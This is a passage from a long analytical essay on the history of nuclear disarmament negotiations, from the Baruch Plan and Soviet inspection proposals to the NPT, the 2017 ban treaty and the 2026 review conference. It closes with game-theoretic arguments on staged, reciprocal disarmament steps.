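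Baruch had some grounds for complaint, since he had never proposed that Washington alone should decide when each stage began. But his delegation's memoranda gave no definite sequence, so a Soviet reader could not have worked out what Moscow had to do, or for how long, before the United States disarmed. Baruch could have published a schedule to refute the charge that Washington would set the timing at its own discretion. Without one, the dispute came down to whether the Soviet Union should trust the United States, and the majority that usually voted with it, to draw up a fair schedule later.

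### Moscow accepts inspectors

The Soviet Union kept the ban and the three-month deadline from its June 1946 proposal in the years that followed, but its position on control moved a fair distance in the first year. An American government chronology, reproduced by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, is therefore misleading about control when it describes the proposal as having "in essence, remained the Soviet position through the succeeding years."

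The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through Soviet documents. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, complained that Moscow was conducting a "passive defense". He wrote that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov then gave a speech on disarmament at the UN, and the Americans attacked his proposals because they didn't mention control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. He wanted atomic inspection kept apart from inspection of other arms reductions, because atomic inspection would be permanent and the other temporary.

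The record suggests that criticism had some effect, but it does not show whether Stalin ever expected inspectors to arrive. A government can offer inspection to avoid looking obstructive, so it is more useful to ask what the offers would have required if the other side had accepted them.

Early in 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed that, as soon as the convention took effect, an international body should control and inspect every existing plant that made nuclear fuel. By Gromyko's account, other delegations asked that the control agency be set up before inspection began and that inspection of raw materials start at the same time as inspection of plants. The Soviet Union accepted both changes. The Americans still objected, arguing that the stages were a separate question that the UNAEC could settle later.

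This was one of the better Soviet proposals. In its amended form, inspectors would have entered Oak Ridge and Hanford when they entered Soviet mines. In Wallace's terms, each side would have shown a card in the same round. Gromyko accused Washington of wanting control of other countries' raw materials while keeping its own plants free, and asked whether raw materials were more dangerous than an atomic bomb. He overlooked the technical reason for starting with ore, which was to keep anyone from supplying a hidden plant. But that reason did not require a delay in controlling American plants, and Washington made his accusation more plausible by refusing to discuss a date.

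On 11 June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed a fuller plan. An international control commission would periodically inspect mines and plants, check stocks of atomic materials, and study production as far as needed to control how states used these materials. It could demand reports from governments and verify them. If it had grounds to suspect that a state was breaking the ban, it could carry out a special investigation. States would keep ownership of their plants.

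The UNAEC's majority wanted the agency to own and manage the dangerous plants and to license others, and on 5 April 1948 its working committee resolved that the Soviet plan would not ensure effective control. The American and Soviet delegations were partly arguing about different dangers. The majority feared that a government might secretly take material from its own plant between inspections or build another plant. Gromyko feared that the agency could decide where the Soviet Union built power stations. He said his government would never let foreigners control its economy or any branch of it, and predicted that American financiers would run the agency.

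Much of the argument was about special investigations. The majority complained that the inspectors needed a suspicion before they could start one. Gromyko found the complaint absurd, and asked whether anyone imagined special investigations as a sort of "gallivanting about the territory of a foreign State" for no reason. He had a point about the burden on the host country, but a well-hidden plant gives nobody a reason to look. The commission might have found a reason in its routine work, for instance if a mine's output did not match what the refineries received. But if the mine was secret too, the 1947 plan left the commission dependent on some other source of information about it.

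Andrei Vyshinsky made a sharper accusation at the General Assembly in 1948. According to a summary of his speech in a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, he said the Americans had at first praised inspection as the most effective method of control, but decided it was useless without ownership once the Soviet Union offered inspection. The accusation was unfair to the consultants, who had preferred ownership to inspection from the beginning, but fairer to Baruch, who had loosened the plan's provisions for owning mines and relied more on licences and inspectors.

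### Both conventions at once

In the same speech Vyshinsky offered a concession. His delegation had always wanted control to begin at every stage of production simultaneously, and it would now agree to the prohibition taking effect at the same time as control. Two years earlier Gromyko had wanted the ban first and the measures to enforce it afterwards. The offer appeared to remove the main objection to that order, since the United States would no longer have to disarm before a treaty on control was in force.

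The Assembly approved the majority's plan anyway. On 4 November 1948 it also asked the UNAEC's six permanent members to consult and find out whether they had any basis for agreement. The six were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Canada, and they first met on 9 August 1949.

Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British representative, tried to avoid the old quarrel by circulating a list of eight topics that began with the system of control, put prohibition fourth and left stages until last. Semyon Tsarapkin, for the Soviet Union, immediately asked to combine the first and fourth topics and to discuss prohibition before anything else. He then submitted amendments calling for the UNAEC to draft one convention on prohibition and another on control, to take effect simultaneously. Within three months of the prohibition convention taking effect, states would destroy all existing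 weapons. They would use the material in them for peaceful purposes.

T. F. Tsiang of China went through the Soviet text line by line and found he could accept much of it. The two sides agreed that nobody should make, own or use atomic weapons, and that states should get rid of existing stocks. He said the Soviet and British texts on those stocks differed only in the three-month limit, which belonged under the heading of stages.

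He had found the main flaw in the offer. The two conventions would start on the same day, but control would take longer to carry out than the ban. If both had come into force on 1 January 1950, the United States would have had to break up its last bomb by the beginning of April. The control commission, then three months old, might have hired its first inspectors and sent a few to Hanford, but it could not have surveyed the Soviet Union's uranium, let alone satisfied anyone that it had found all the mines. The ban would have been complete a few years before control was, which was very nearly the order Gromyko had proposed in 1946.

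Simultaneity therefore answered the objection to a ban without any treaty on inspection, but it barely addressed the concern that a ban might take effect before inspection worked. Cadogan raised this concern in the second meeting. He said the Soviet proposal might be good enough in logic but not in experience, because states that had atomic weapons needed protection before they would give them up. There would be no prohibition until a system of control "had been worked out and had proved effective". Three days later, Hickerson said more bluntly that his government would keep its atomic weapons until a control system ensured that no nation could make them "with any degree of impunity". He did not believe anyone could expect it to do otherwise.

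The parties could perhaps have fixed the timing by replacing the three months with a longer period, or by requiring the United States to destroy a share of its bombs each time inspectors took charge of an agreed group of mines and plants. That would have been close to the treaty Wallace wanted. The Soviet Union could have held the United States to an obligation to disarm, and the United States would have kept some bombs until inspection covered a good part of the world.

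A better timetable would not have settled the argument about what inspectors could do. If periodic visits to nationally owned plants could not show whether material was missing, as the majority believed, they would have been no more useful after ten years than after three months. Tsarapkin weakened his case by calling control a secondary problem that derived from prohibition and by not supplying his amendments on the remaining seven topics when the others asked for them. His reason was that the outcome on prohibition would influence everything else, but the two conventions could not begin together unless both had been written. Hickerson complained, with some reason, that the Soviet amendments were obscure about controls and repeated proposals that the UNAEC had already discussed in detail.

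The Soviet delegates could make a similar complaint about the American conditions. "Proved effective" and "any degree of impunity" were as vague as the test the majority had set in 1946. Any inspection system leaves some chance of a secret plant, and the American government would presumably have had a large say in whether that chance was small enough. According to the Wilson Center's summary, a draft Soviet directive of November 1948 likewise dismissed quotas on atomic production as useless unless states also prohibited the weapons. Moscow would not accept limits on its industry in return for a ban that would take effect only when other governments were confident in the inspections.

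The six powers held their fourth meeting on 25 August 1949, four days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Once the Soviet Union had a stock of weapons, the three-month clause would have required both countries to give up weapons, and Wallace's two hidden cards mattered much less after the test. The positions on control barely moved. In 1951 Western governments proposed that countries disclose and verify all their armaments step by step, but they kept the majority plan as the basis for atomic control unless someone devised a system at least as effective. According to ICAAD's chronology, the Soviet Union again offered prohibition and "strict international control" simultaneously in January 1952, and again limited the control body's right to interfere. The American monopoly had made it harder to agree on the order of steps, but the two sides still disagreed about inspection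 after it ended.

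## The case for separate limited agreements: from general disarmament to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In January 1952 the General Assembly set up the UN Disarmament Commission to deal with atomic weapons and ordinary armed forces together. Since the American bomb offset the Soviet army, a treaty that covered only one of the two would have left one side feeling weaker. But combining them meant governments had to agree on troops, budgets, tanks and bombs before they could act on any of them. From 1954 the American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian governments did most of the bargaining in a subcommittee that met in private.

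### The plans of 1954 and 1955

On 11 June 1954 Britain and France proposed a plan in three phases. Selwyn Lloyd, a Foreign Office minister, explained it to the House of Commons later that month (Hansard, 1954). In the first phase, the parties would only create an international control organ and put its inspectors in position. In the second, they would make half the agreed cuts in conventional forces and stop making nuclear weapons. In the third, they would make the remaining cuts and eliminate nuclear weapons. The control organ would decide when each phase began.

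The cuts fell unequally on the two sides, because Moscow would have to start shrinking its army before Washington gave up any bombs. The Soviet delegate said discussing details was a waste of time until the West accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on using nuclear weapons. In a September speech, however, Vyshinsky dropped the demand for an unconditional ban and agreed to negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French plan. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American arms control agency, dates the shift in Soviet policy to that speech.

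The gap then narrowed quickly. In April 1955 Britain and France offered to begin eliminating nuclear weapons after three-quarters of the conventional cuts, instead of after all of them. On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted this, along with a single control organ and the Western ceilings on troops. The ceilings were 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Jules Moch, the French negotiator, said it all looked too good to be true. His British colleague Anthony Nutting told the Commons that it was an important step forward but that the powers of the control organ were still unclear (Hansard, 1955).

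The Soviet Union also conceded in its proposal that a government could evade international control and make nuclear weapons secretly. Premier Bulganin said the next day that it was "possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Western delegates had been saying this for years. Yet the same proposal called for complete nuclear disarmament, which nobody would be able to confirm. To get round this problem, Moscow proposed to begin with things that people could see. Observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would watch for preparations for a surprise attack, and all states would stop testing nuclear weapons. More trust might then make stricter inspection possible or unnecessary.

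After nine years of argument, the two sides still had much the same disagreement over whether moving from one stage to the next should be discretionary or follow a fixed sequence. The Western governments wanted inspectors in place before each stage began, and the next stage to depend on a report from the control organ. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors to arrive as the stage began and the stages to follow a timetable of six to twelve months each. Soviet writers called the Western conditions "residual elements of Baruch Plan", while Western diplomats complained that the Soviet stages were completely automatic.

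A staged plan before the subcommittee in 1956 might have left the parties a great deal of discretion. Under the rule printed in Hansard's *Passage from the First to the Second Stage of Disarmament* (1956), an executive committee would have to decide unanimously, before the second stage could begin, that states had carried out the first stage, that the control organ could supervise the second, and that "the necessary conditions of confidence" existed. Inspectors could supply evidence on the first two points, but any member of the committee could stop disarmament by saying that it did not feel confident.

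The Soviet acceptance of May 1955 did not lead to an agreement. At the Geneva summit in July, President Eisenhower proposed a new idea, "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. In September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before the summit. Harold Macmillan, the British Foreign Secretary, gave the official reason in November: the Western offers had always depended on a comprehensive agreement with effective control, and Moscow had not accepted adequate control (Hansard, 1955).

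Macmillan was right about the inspectors, but the episode shows a weakness of comprehensive plans. Both sides had accepted the same troop levels and the same moment for starting nuclear disarmament, but because each concession depended on all the others, neither side had to honour any of them. In December, a delegate told the General Assembly that other proposals had since superseded the considerable agreement on a staged plan (United Nations, 1955).

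### Taking one piece out of the package

When Lloyd explained the Anglo-French plan in 1954, the Labour MP Christopher Mayhew asked whether governments might agree to a separate ban on nuclear tests. He pointed out that nobody could keep a test secret, so a ban would be unusually easy to enforce. Lloyd called this "a matter of detail" and doubted that a ban on big explosions would stop states from experimenting in other ways. His government held that any plan had to cover everything.

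The Soviet Union was the first great power to abandon that principle. In March 1956 it proposed "partial measures" that states could carry out whether or not they agreed on general disarmament. States would stop testing thermonuclear weapons, keep atomic weapons out of Germany and cut military budgets by up to 15 per cent. Gromyko said that tying conventional to atomic disarmament had been a serious obstacle to agreement. He could still have been right about this even though the list suited Moscow, since the clause on Germany would have affected mainly NATO.

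By the spring of 1957 the two sides had swapped positions. Moscow opened with a comprehensive plan, while the West wanted partial measures. In April the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, accepted the Western approach. Stassen told Zorin in his *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* that Washington had authorised him to seek a partial agreement as a safeguarded first step. Then in August the Western governments presented their partial measures as a package, and states had to accept all of it before any one measure, such as a test ban, could take effect. The package was smaller than before, but a dispute about any item would still hold up the rest, and Clemens and Griffiths think this virtually ruled out an early agreement.

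### The two drafts of 1962

Governments tried once more to negotiate comprehensive disarmament. In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years, keeping only police with light weapons. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the speech made such an impression that the Soviet and American governments both felt obliged from then on to have a detailed plan for "general and complete disarmament". In March 1962 a committee of eighteen nations met in Geneva to discuss the idea, though France refused to attend. The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on 15 March, and the United States submitted an outline of one on 18 April. Both would have eliminated national armies and nuclear weapons in three stages.

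| | American outline | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three years for each of the first two stages, no fixed period for the third | Four years for all three stages |
| Missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons | Cut by 30 per cent in the first stage, then by half of what remained, then to zero | Destroy all of them in the first stage |
| American and Soviet troops after the first stage | 2.1 million each | 1.7 million each |
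| Nuclear weapons themselves | Stop making explosive material in the first stage, reduce stocks in the second, eliminate them in the third | Eliminate them in the second stage |
| Foreign bases | Close some agreed bases in the second stage | Close all of them and bring troops home in the first stage |

Each first stage suited the government that wrote it. The American one would have cut both sides' weapons by the same percentage, which favoured the United States because it had many more long-range bombers and missiles in 1962. If one side has 1,000 and the other 200, a 30 per cent cut leaves them with 700 and 140, and the stronger side still has five times as many. The Soviet first stage would have eliminated the American lead and sent American troops home, while a Soviet army of more than a million men stayed within reach of Western Europe. In less than two years, the United States would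 have lost its main means of deterring that army.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what inspectors could count. In September 1961 their negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed on a statement of principles for the talks, but only after McCloy removed a sentence that Zorin would not accept. It said that inspectors should check both that states had destroyed the weapons they promised to destroy and that the weapons they kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Zorin objected that checking the remaining weapons would be control over armaments instead of control over disarmament, and would amount to espionage.

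The Americans complained that watching missiles being destroyed did not show inspectors how many were left. If a government declared 100 missiles and burned 30 in front of inspectors, they would know that 30 were gone but not whether 70 or 170 remained. But counting the rest would mean finding out where they were, and a country with few missiles depended on its rival not knowing that. Moscow had good reason to fear that inspectors would give the United States a list of targets while most American missiles were still in service.

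I think both objections were sound, so better drafting could not remove them. The Americans suggested a compromise in which each country would divide its territory into zones and open a few at a time, chosen so that a cheat could not predict them. Inspectors would see less at first, but they would still see everything in the open zones. In September 1962 Gromyko also changed the Soviet position. Each side could keep a limited number of missiles until the end of the second stage, as a guard against cheating, and the whole programme would take five years. Clemens and Griffiths acknowledge that the Soviet changes of late 1961 and late 1962 narrowed the gap, but they doubt that any of the Soviet plans offered a basis for agreement, because each contained so many one-sided measures.

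### What governments agreed instead

While these plans failed, governments concluded three agreements on parts of the problem.

The first limited agreement created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. Eisenhower had proposed it to the General Assembly in December 1953. The agency would help countries use atomic energy peacefully and send inspectors to check that they did not use its help for military purposes. It did not own mines or run plants, and it could inspect only what a state had put under its safeguards. The nuclear powers did not have to give up any weapons.

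This was much closer to what Moscow had offered in June 1947 than to anything in the American plans. The French scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt advised his country's delegation at the time and later chaired the IAEA's board. His *A forerunner of the NPT?* finds that the inspection commission Gromyko proposed in 1947 had a role very similar to the IAEA's. The Western majority had rejected that kind of inspection as too weak in the 1940s, but much less depended on it in 1957, because the United States would still have its arsenal if an inspector missed something in a small country's reactor.

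The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. The American, Soviet and British governments had stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Their delegates held well over 300 meetings on a permanent ban. They kept returning to underground tests because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

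That summer they gave up on banning underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. The treaty has no inspectors, because each government could detect the banned tests with its own aircraft and instruments. Mayhew's 1954 argument had proved good, at least for explosions that nobody could hide.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not help anyone else to get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear materials. In return they may have nuclear power, and under Article VI every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the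 arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which was the aim of the 1962 plan.

### Why separate treaties worked

One advantage of the three agreements is that none depends on another. When the Geneva talks on general disarmament failed, the IAEA kept inspecting reactors and the test ban went ahead. If the test ban had been a clause in the first stage of the 1962 drafts, atmospheric tests would presumably have continued while delegates argued about counting missiles.

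Separate agreements also let negotiators limit each promise to what they could verify. In a comprehensive plan, the hardest promise to verify determines how strict all the checking must be, since no government will destroy its last bombs without a very thorough search for hidden ones. A limited treaty can leave that promise out. The test ban covered only the tests that instruments could detect, and under the NPT, inspectors had to account for nuclear materials in countries that mostly had no weapons programme to hide.

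Limited treaties also need fewer willing governments. The test ban took effect even though France and China refused to sign it. No great power would have abolished its army if other major countries had refused to join. Governments also had little need to worry about a transition period. By ending atmospheric tests, they gave up little that they could not get back, and they could resume testing if another country broke the treaty.

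Recent evidence suggests that these treaties survive when others fail. New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor, but the NPT remains in force, with 191 members.

But states got these advantages by leaving out the hardest parts. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, and all the later ones were underground. The preamble of the test ban promised further talks to end all tests for all time, but states did not conclude such a treaty until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The 1963 treaty kept a great deal of radioactive fallout out of people's food, but it may also have reduced the pressure to go further, because the public had feared fallout much more than the underground arms race.

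### The duty without a date

Non-nuclear states make a similar complaint about Article VI. They gave up the right to nuclear weapons when they joined, and inspectors check that they comply. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, no schedule of cuts and nobody to inspect their progress. Goldschmidt, a supporter of the treaty's aims, wrote in 1986 that it had left their disarmament to "an undefined future". This is more open-ended than Baruch's plan, which tied American disarmament to a condition, though a vague one.

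In 1995 the non-nuclear members also gave up their best means of pressure on the nuclear states, the threat of refusing to renew the treaty. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it, and they extended it indefinitely. A non-nuclear state can still withdraw.

The nuclear powers reply that Article VI binds every member and also mentions general disarmament, on which other states have done little. They also argue that it requires negotiation in good faith, not a particular result by a particular date. The International Court of Justice rejected the narrowest version of this reading in 1996, when it advised that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding and set no date.

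They can also fairly claim the fall in nuclear warheads as a success. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reduction came after the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed on limits with each other. But separate treaties can also expire one by one. The last of those limits has now expired, and some of the nuclear powers are enlarging their stocks.

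Another reply is that disarmament depends on security, and that no government will disarm on schedule while its rivals threaten it. This argument is hard to dismiss, but it has the same flaw as the "conditions of confidence" of 1956. The governments that hold the weapons decide whether they feel secure, and their weapons are one reason other governments feel insecure.

I think the best defence of the bargain is that a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and the NPT provides inspectors to check. This defence does not depend on Article VI. A country that left in protest would lose that protection, which is probably one reason so many dissatisfied members have stayed.

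### A ban without the nuclear powers

In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states stopped waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm and negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 of them voted to adopt. It bans making, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join.

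A nuclear-armed state could destroy its weapons before joining and let inspectors confirm this afterwards, or it could join while it still had them. In the second case it would have to take them out of service at once and destroy them under a binding plan with dates. In 2022 the members gave such states at most ten years to finish destroying their weapons. The treaty therefore has the deadline that Article VI lacks, and ten years is much more realistic than the three months Gromyko proposed.

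It does less about verification. The treaty leaves its members to choose the international authority that would oversee the destruction, and it cannot do much about weapons that a government never declares. Goldschmidt thought this problem had become insoluble as arsenals grew. In mid-1946 the United States had about half a dozen bombs and could not have hidden many, but he wrote that a country with thousands could easily conceal a significant number. The Soviet government had admitted this in 1955. Supporters of the ban answer that its purpose is to make nuclear weapons illegitimate, as earlier treaties did for other weapons, and that governments will work out inspection once they want to disarm. They may be right, but so far the treaty binds only states that had already promised in the NPT to have no nuclear weapons.

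### The review conference of 2026

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The conferences of 2015, 2022, and April and May 2026 all ended without an agreed document. Members last agreed on one in 2010, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes.

The immediate cause of the deadlock was a dispute between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme, so the deadlock does not prove that Article VI has failed. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that a single regional issue had also deadlocked each of the two previous conferences, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament.

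The drafts are better evidence on that point than the final breakdown. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first with the last. The first referred to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a halt to production of fissile material for weapons. It also criticised states for expanding and modernising their arsenals, and stated that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. Delegates removed or weakened all of these passages. The last draft still mentioned Article VI, but it put more emphasis on dialogue, transparency and crisis communications. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept it. So if Iran and the United States had resolved their dispute,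 members would probably have adopted a text that set the nuclear powers no new deadline.

Do did not submit the document for a decision. The American delegate said the conference might no longer be relevant. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, in effect answered both sides. She told reporters that the legal obligations remained and that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume other states would keep theirs regardless. The next review conference is due in 2031.

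## When small steps build trust and when they do not

The non-nuclear members of the NPT gave up the bomb when they joined, and many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not done their part. This can happen in any exchange where one side delivers first. Economists and political scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1950s, and much of their work favours dividing a large exchange into small ones. But that advice rests on assumptions that often do not hold for disarmament.

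### Dividing the bargain

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained the case for small steps with an example. Two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Once one of them has paid, the other has a reason to keep his money. Both can foresee this, so neither wants to pay first and the agreement probably fails. If each splits the million into many small gifts, either can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one small gift.

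Dividing one exchange into a series of smaller ones lowers the stakes of each and also gives the parties future dealings to protect. Someone who cheats early in the series loses all the exchanges still to come, whereas someone who cheats in a single exchange loses nothing further. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because the parties value their future dealings more than whatever they could gain by cheating today.

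He also recommended that two adversaries facing a large negotiation practice by settling some minor matters first, to find out whether the other side understood the value of a good reputation. A record of successful deals would also make it easier to propose the next one without looking desperate. He warned against tying every minor issue to the main one, because a government that offered to discuss a small point would then seem eager for the whole settlement. The Western governments tied issues together in a similar way in August 1957, when they made a test ban conditional on the rest of their package.

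### An example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each have missiles worth 100 to their owner, and that each values the removal of the other's missiles at 160. If both disarm completely, each loses 100 and gains 160, for a net gain of 60.

Suppose first that they disarm all at once. An honest party whose partner cheats loses 100 and gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the partner is honest, the honest party should go ahead only if 60*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*). So *p* must be above 100/160, or 62.5 per cent, which is a lot of confidence to have in a rival.

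Now suppose they disarm in ten equal steps. In each step, both sides give up a tenth of their missiles at the same time, and each loses 10 and gains 16, a net gain of 6. If either side cheats, the other stops. An honest party therefore loses 10 if its partner cheats at the first step, and gains 60 if its partner completes all ten. It should go ahead if 60*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 10/70, or about 14 per cent.

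| When the partner cheats | Honest party's result | Partner's result |
|---|---|---|
| In a single exchange | −100 | +160 |
| At step 1 of 10 | −10 | +16 |
| At step 2 | −4 | +22 |
| At step 3 | +2 | +28 |
| At step 10 | +44 | +70 |
| Never | +60 | +60 |

After two completed steps, the honest party has gained 12, which is more than it can lose in the third. From then on, it comes out ahead even if its partner cheats.

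The example makes three assumptions that favor gradual disarmament: each tenth of the missiles is worth the same to the rival, both sides give up equal amounts at each step, and each can see at once whether the other has done so. If any of these assumptions fails, small steps protect the honest party much less, and sometimes not at all. Even if all three hold, neither side has a reason to carry out the tenth step, because the other does better by cheating.

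### What a first step can reveal

Acheson hoped in 1946 that a first stage would show whether Stalin kept his agreements. The economist Joel Watson studied such a test in *Starting Small and Commitment*. In his model, neither of two partners knows whether the other is trustworthy. They agree on how much to stake, and each then chooses whether to cooperate or betray. Under the most efficient arrangements, they generally start small and let the stakes grow. Their choices quickly reveal who is trustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however little they trust each other at the start.

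The example shows why pessimism need not prevent cooperation. If the first step were worth 1 instead of 10, an honest party would need only about 1.6 per cent confidence in its partner's honesty to risk taking it, even if a dishonest partner would cheat immediately.

But the test works only if cheats reveal themselves while little is at stake. A research grant summary on Grantome, a grants database, applies this idea to treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. A country that would gain nothing from long-term cooperation may cheat at once for a small gain. The partner in the table, however, gains 16 by cheating at the first step and 70 by waiting until the last, so it behaves exactly like an honest partner for nine steps. After nine successes, the other side could rule out an impatient cheat but would still know very little about whether its partner was a patient one.

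Larger stakes later make waiting even more attractive to cheats. A schedule exposes them early only if the stakes grow slowly enough that they would rather take a small prize now than wait for a bigger one. The partners also have to keep to the schedule, and they may want to speed up once the first steps have gone well. When Watson applies a strict test for renegotiation, his result differs from the quick separation he finds otherwise.

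In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that a government can prove its good faith through a costly signal, an action that an untrustworthy government would be less willing to take. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Small first steps are safer, but they are weaker evidence of good intentions. If a step would do a state little harm even if its partner cheated, a government with bad intentions could take it too. In 1946, for example, a state might have opened its university laboratories to foreigners while hiding a uranium mine. A large concession is more convincing because it is more dangerous to make. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men without waiting for matching Western cuts, which was hard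 to explain as preparation for an attack on Western Europe.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes tested Kydd's model on people in a laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This is some evidence that people read costly signals roughly as the theory predicts, although players in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

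### Going first without an agreement

Schelling's donors have already agreed to an exchange, but Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, wanted to help governments that could not agree on one. He told Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that every Cold War move produced "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image" (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). He reasoned that if threats were returned in this way, concessions might be too.

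He called his method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and set out rules for it in a 1962 book that the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes at length. A government should announce each initiative before carrying it out, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. Its initiatives should vary, involving science, trade and law as well as weapons. It should keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond, but take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

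The promise to keep going prevents one rebuff from ending the process, while the rule about risk limits what the first side can lose. A rival could still collect a series of small concessions and give nothing in return. Osgood could reply that such concessions would be too small to matter much, but Kydd's reasoning suggests that concessions that small may also fail to change a suspicious government's mind.

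The best-known trial of small steps came in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two governments had agreed on a hotline. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed that summer.

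This fits Osgood's theory but supports it less strongly than it appears to. Neither government gave up anything that would limit its future choices. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both governments had also come through the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn, which gave them a strong separate reason to reduce tension.

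By the autumn of 1963 the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought this was partly because it had succeeded too well. The Soviet government began to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to respond or lose goodwill. West Germany objected, and an American election was approaching. A series of voluntary steps has no agreed stopping point, so a government may go further than its allies or voters will accept.

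### A reason to take the last step

At the tenth and last step in the example, a party gains 6 by keeping its promise and 16 by cheating. A cheater has no later steps to lose, so both sides should cheat unless the penalty for cheating is more than 10.

Foresight makes this worse. If both sides expect the tenth step to fail, the ninth becomes the last one that matters, and by the same calculation they should expect it to fail too. This reasoning repeats back to the first step, so two sides that think far enough ahead would never begin. People often cooperate for longer than this argument predicts, but a government would be unwise to bet its security on a rival's failure to plan ahead.

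One solution is to continue the relationship after the last step. Many treaties have no final step. An NPT member that cheated in any year would risk losing both nuclear trade and its neighbours' restraint. Sanctions can also deter a state from cheating if it believes that others will impose them.

Negotiators can also shrink the last step. In the example, a cheat gains exactly the value of the missiles it keeps, so a final step worth 1 needs a penalty of only a little over 1. Earlier steps can be larger for the same penalty, because a cheat would also lose the gains from the steps still to come. If the penalty is *P*, the last step can be as large as *P*. The one before can be as large as 1.6*P*, since a cheat would lose the 0.6*P* it expected to gain from the last step as well as paying the penalty. By the same reasoning, each step can be 1.6 times as large as the one after it. In a ten-step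 schedule with these proportions, a penalty of about 0.55 is enough, compared with 10 when the steps are equal.

The drawback of this saving is that the first step is now worth about 38, and an honest party must be about 39 per cent confident that its partner is honest to take it, if a dishonest partner would cheat immediately. Small steps protect the honest party from cheating at the stage where they occur, whether early or late. A plan could have small steps at both stages, but it would need more steps and probably more years.

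The historical plans did not taper in this way. The American outline of 1962 cut missiles and bombers by roughly equal amounts at each stage, and Baruch left all of the American bombs until late. His plan therefore needed a strong penalty at the end, which gives some support to his insistence on punishment that no state could veto. But the United States would have had the most to gain by stopping at that point, and it is hard to see who could have punished it.

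### Unequal steps and shifting power

Suppose in the first step one side gives up missiles worth 50 and the other gives up missiles worth 5. The second side has gained 80 and lost 5, which puts it at +75. Completing the plan would leave it at +60, so it does better to stop. The first side is at −42 and badly needs the rest of the exchange. The second side can therefore refuse to continue unless it gets better terms, and it may do so even if it was sincere when it signed.

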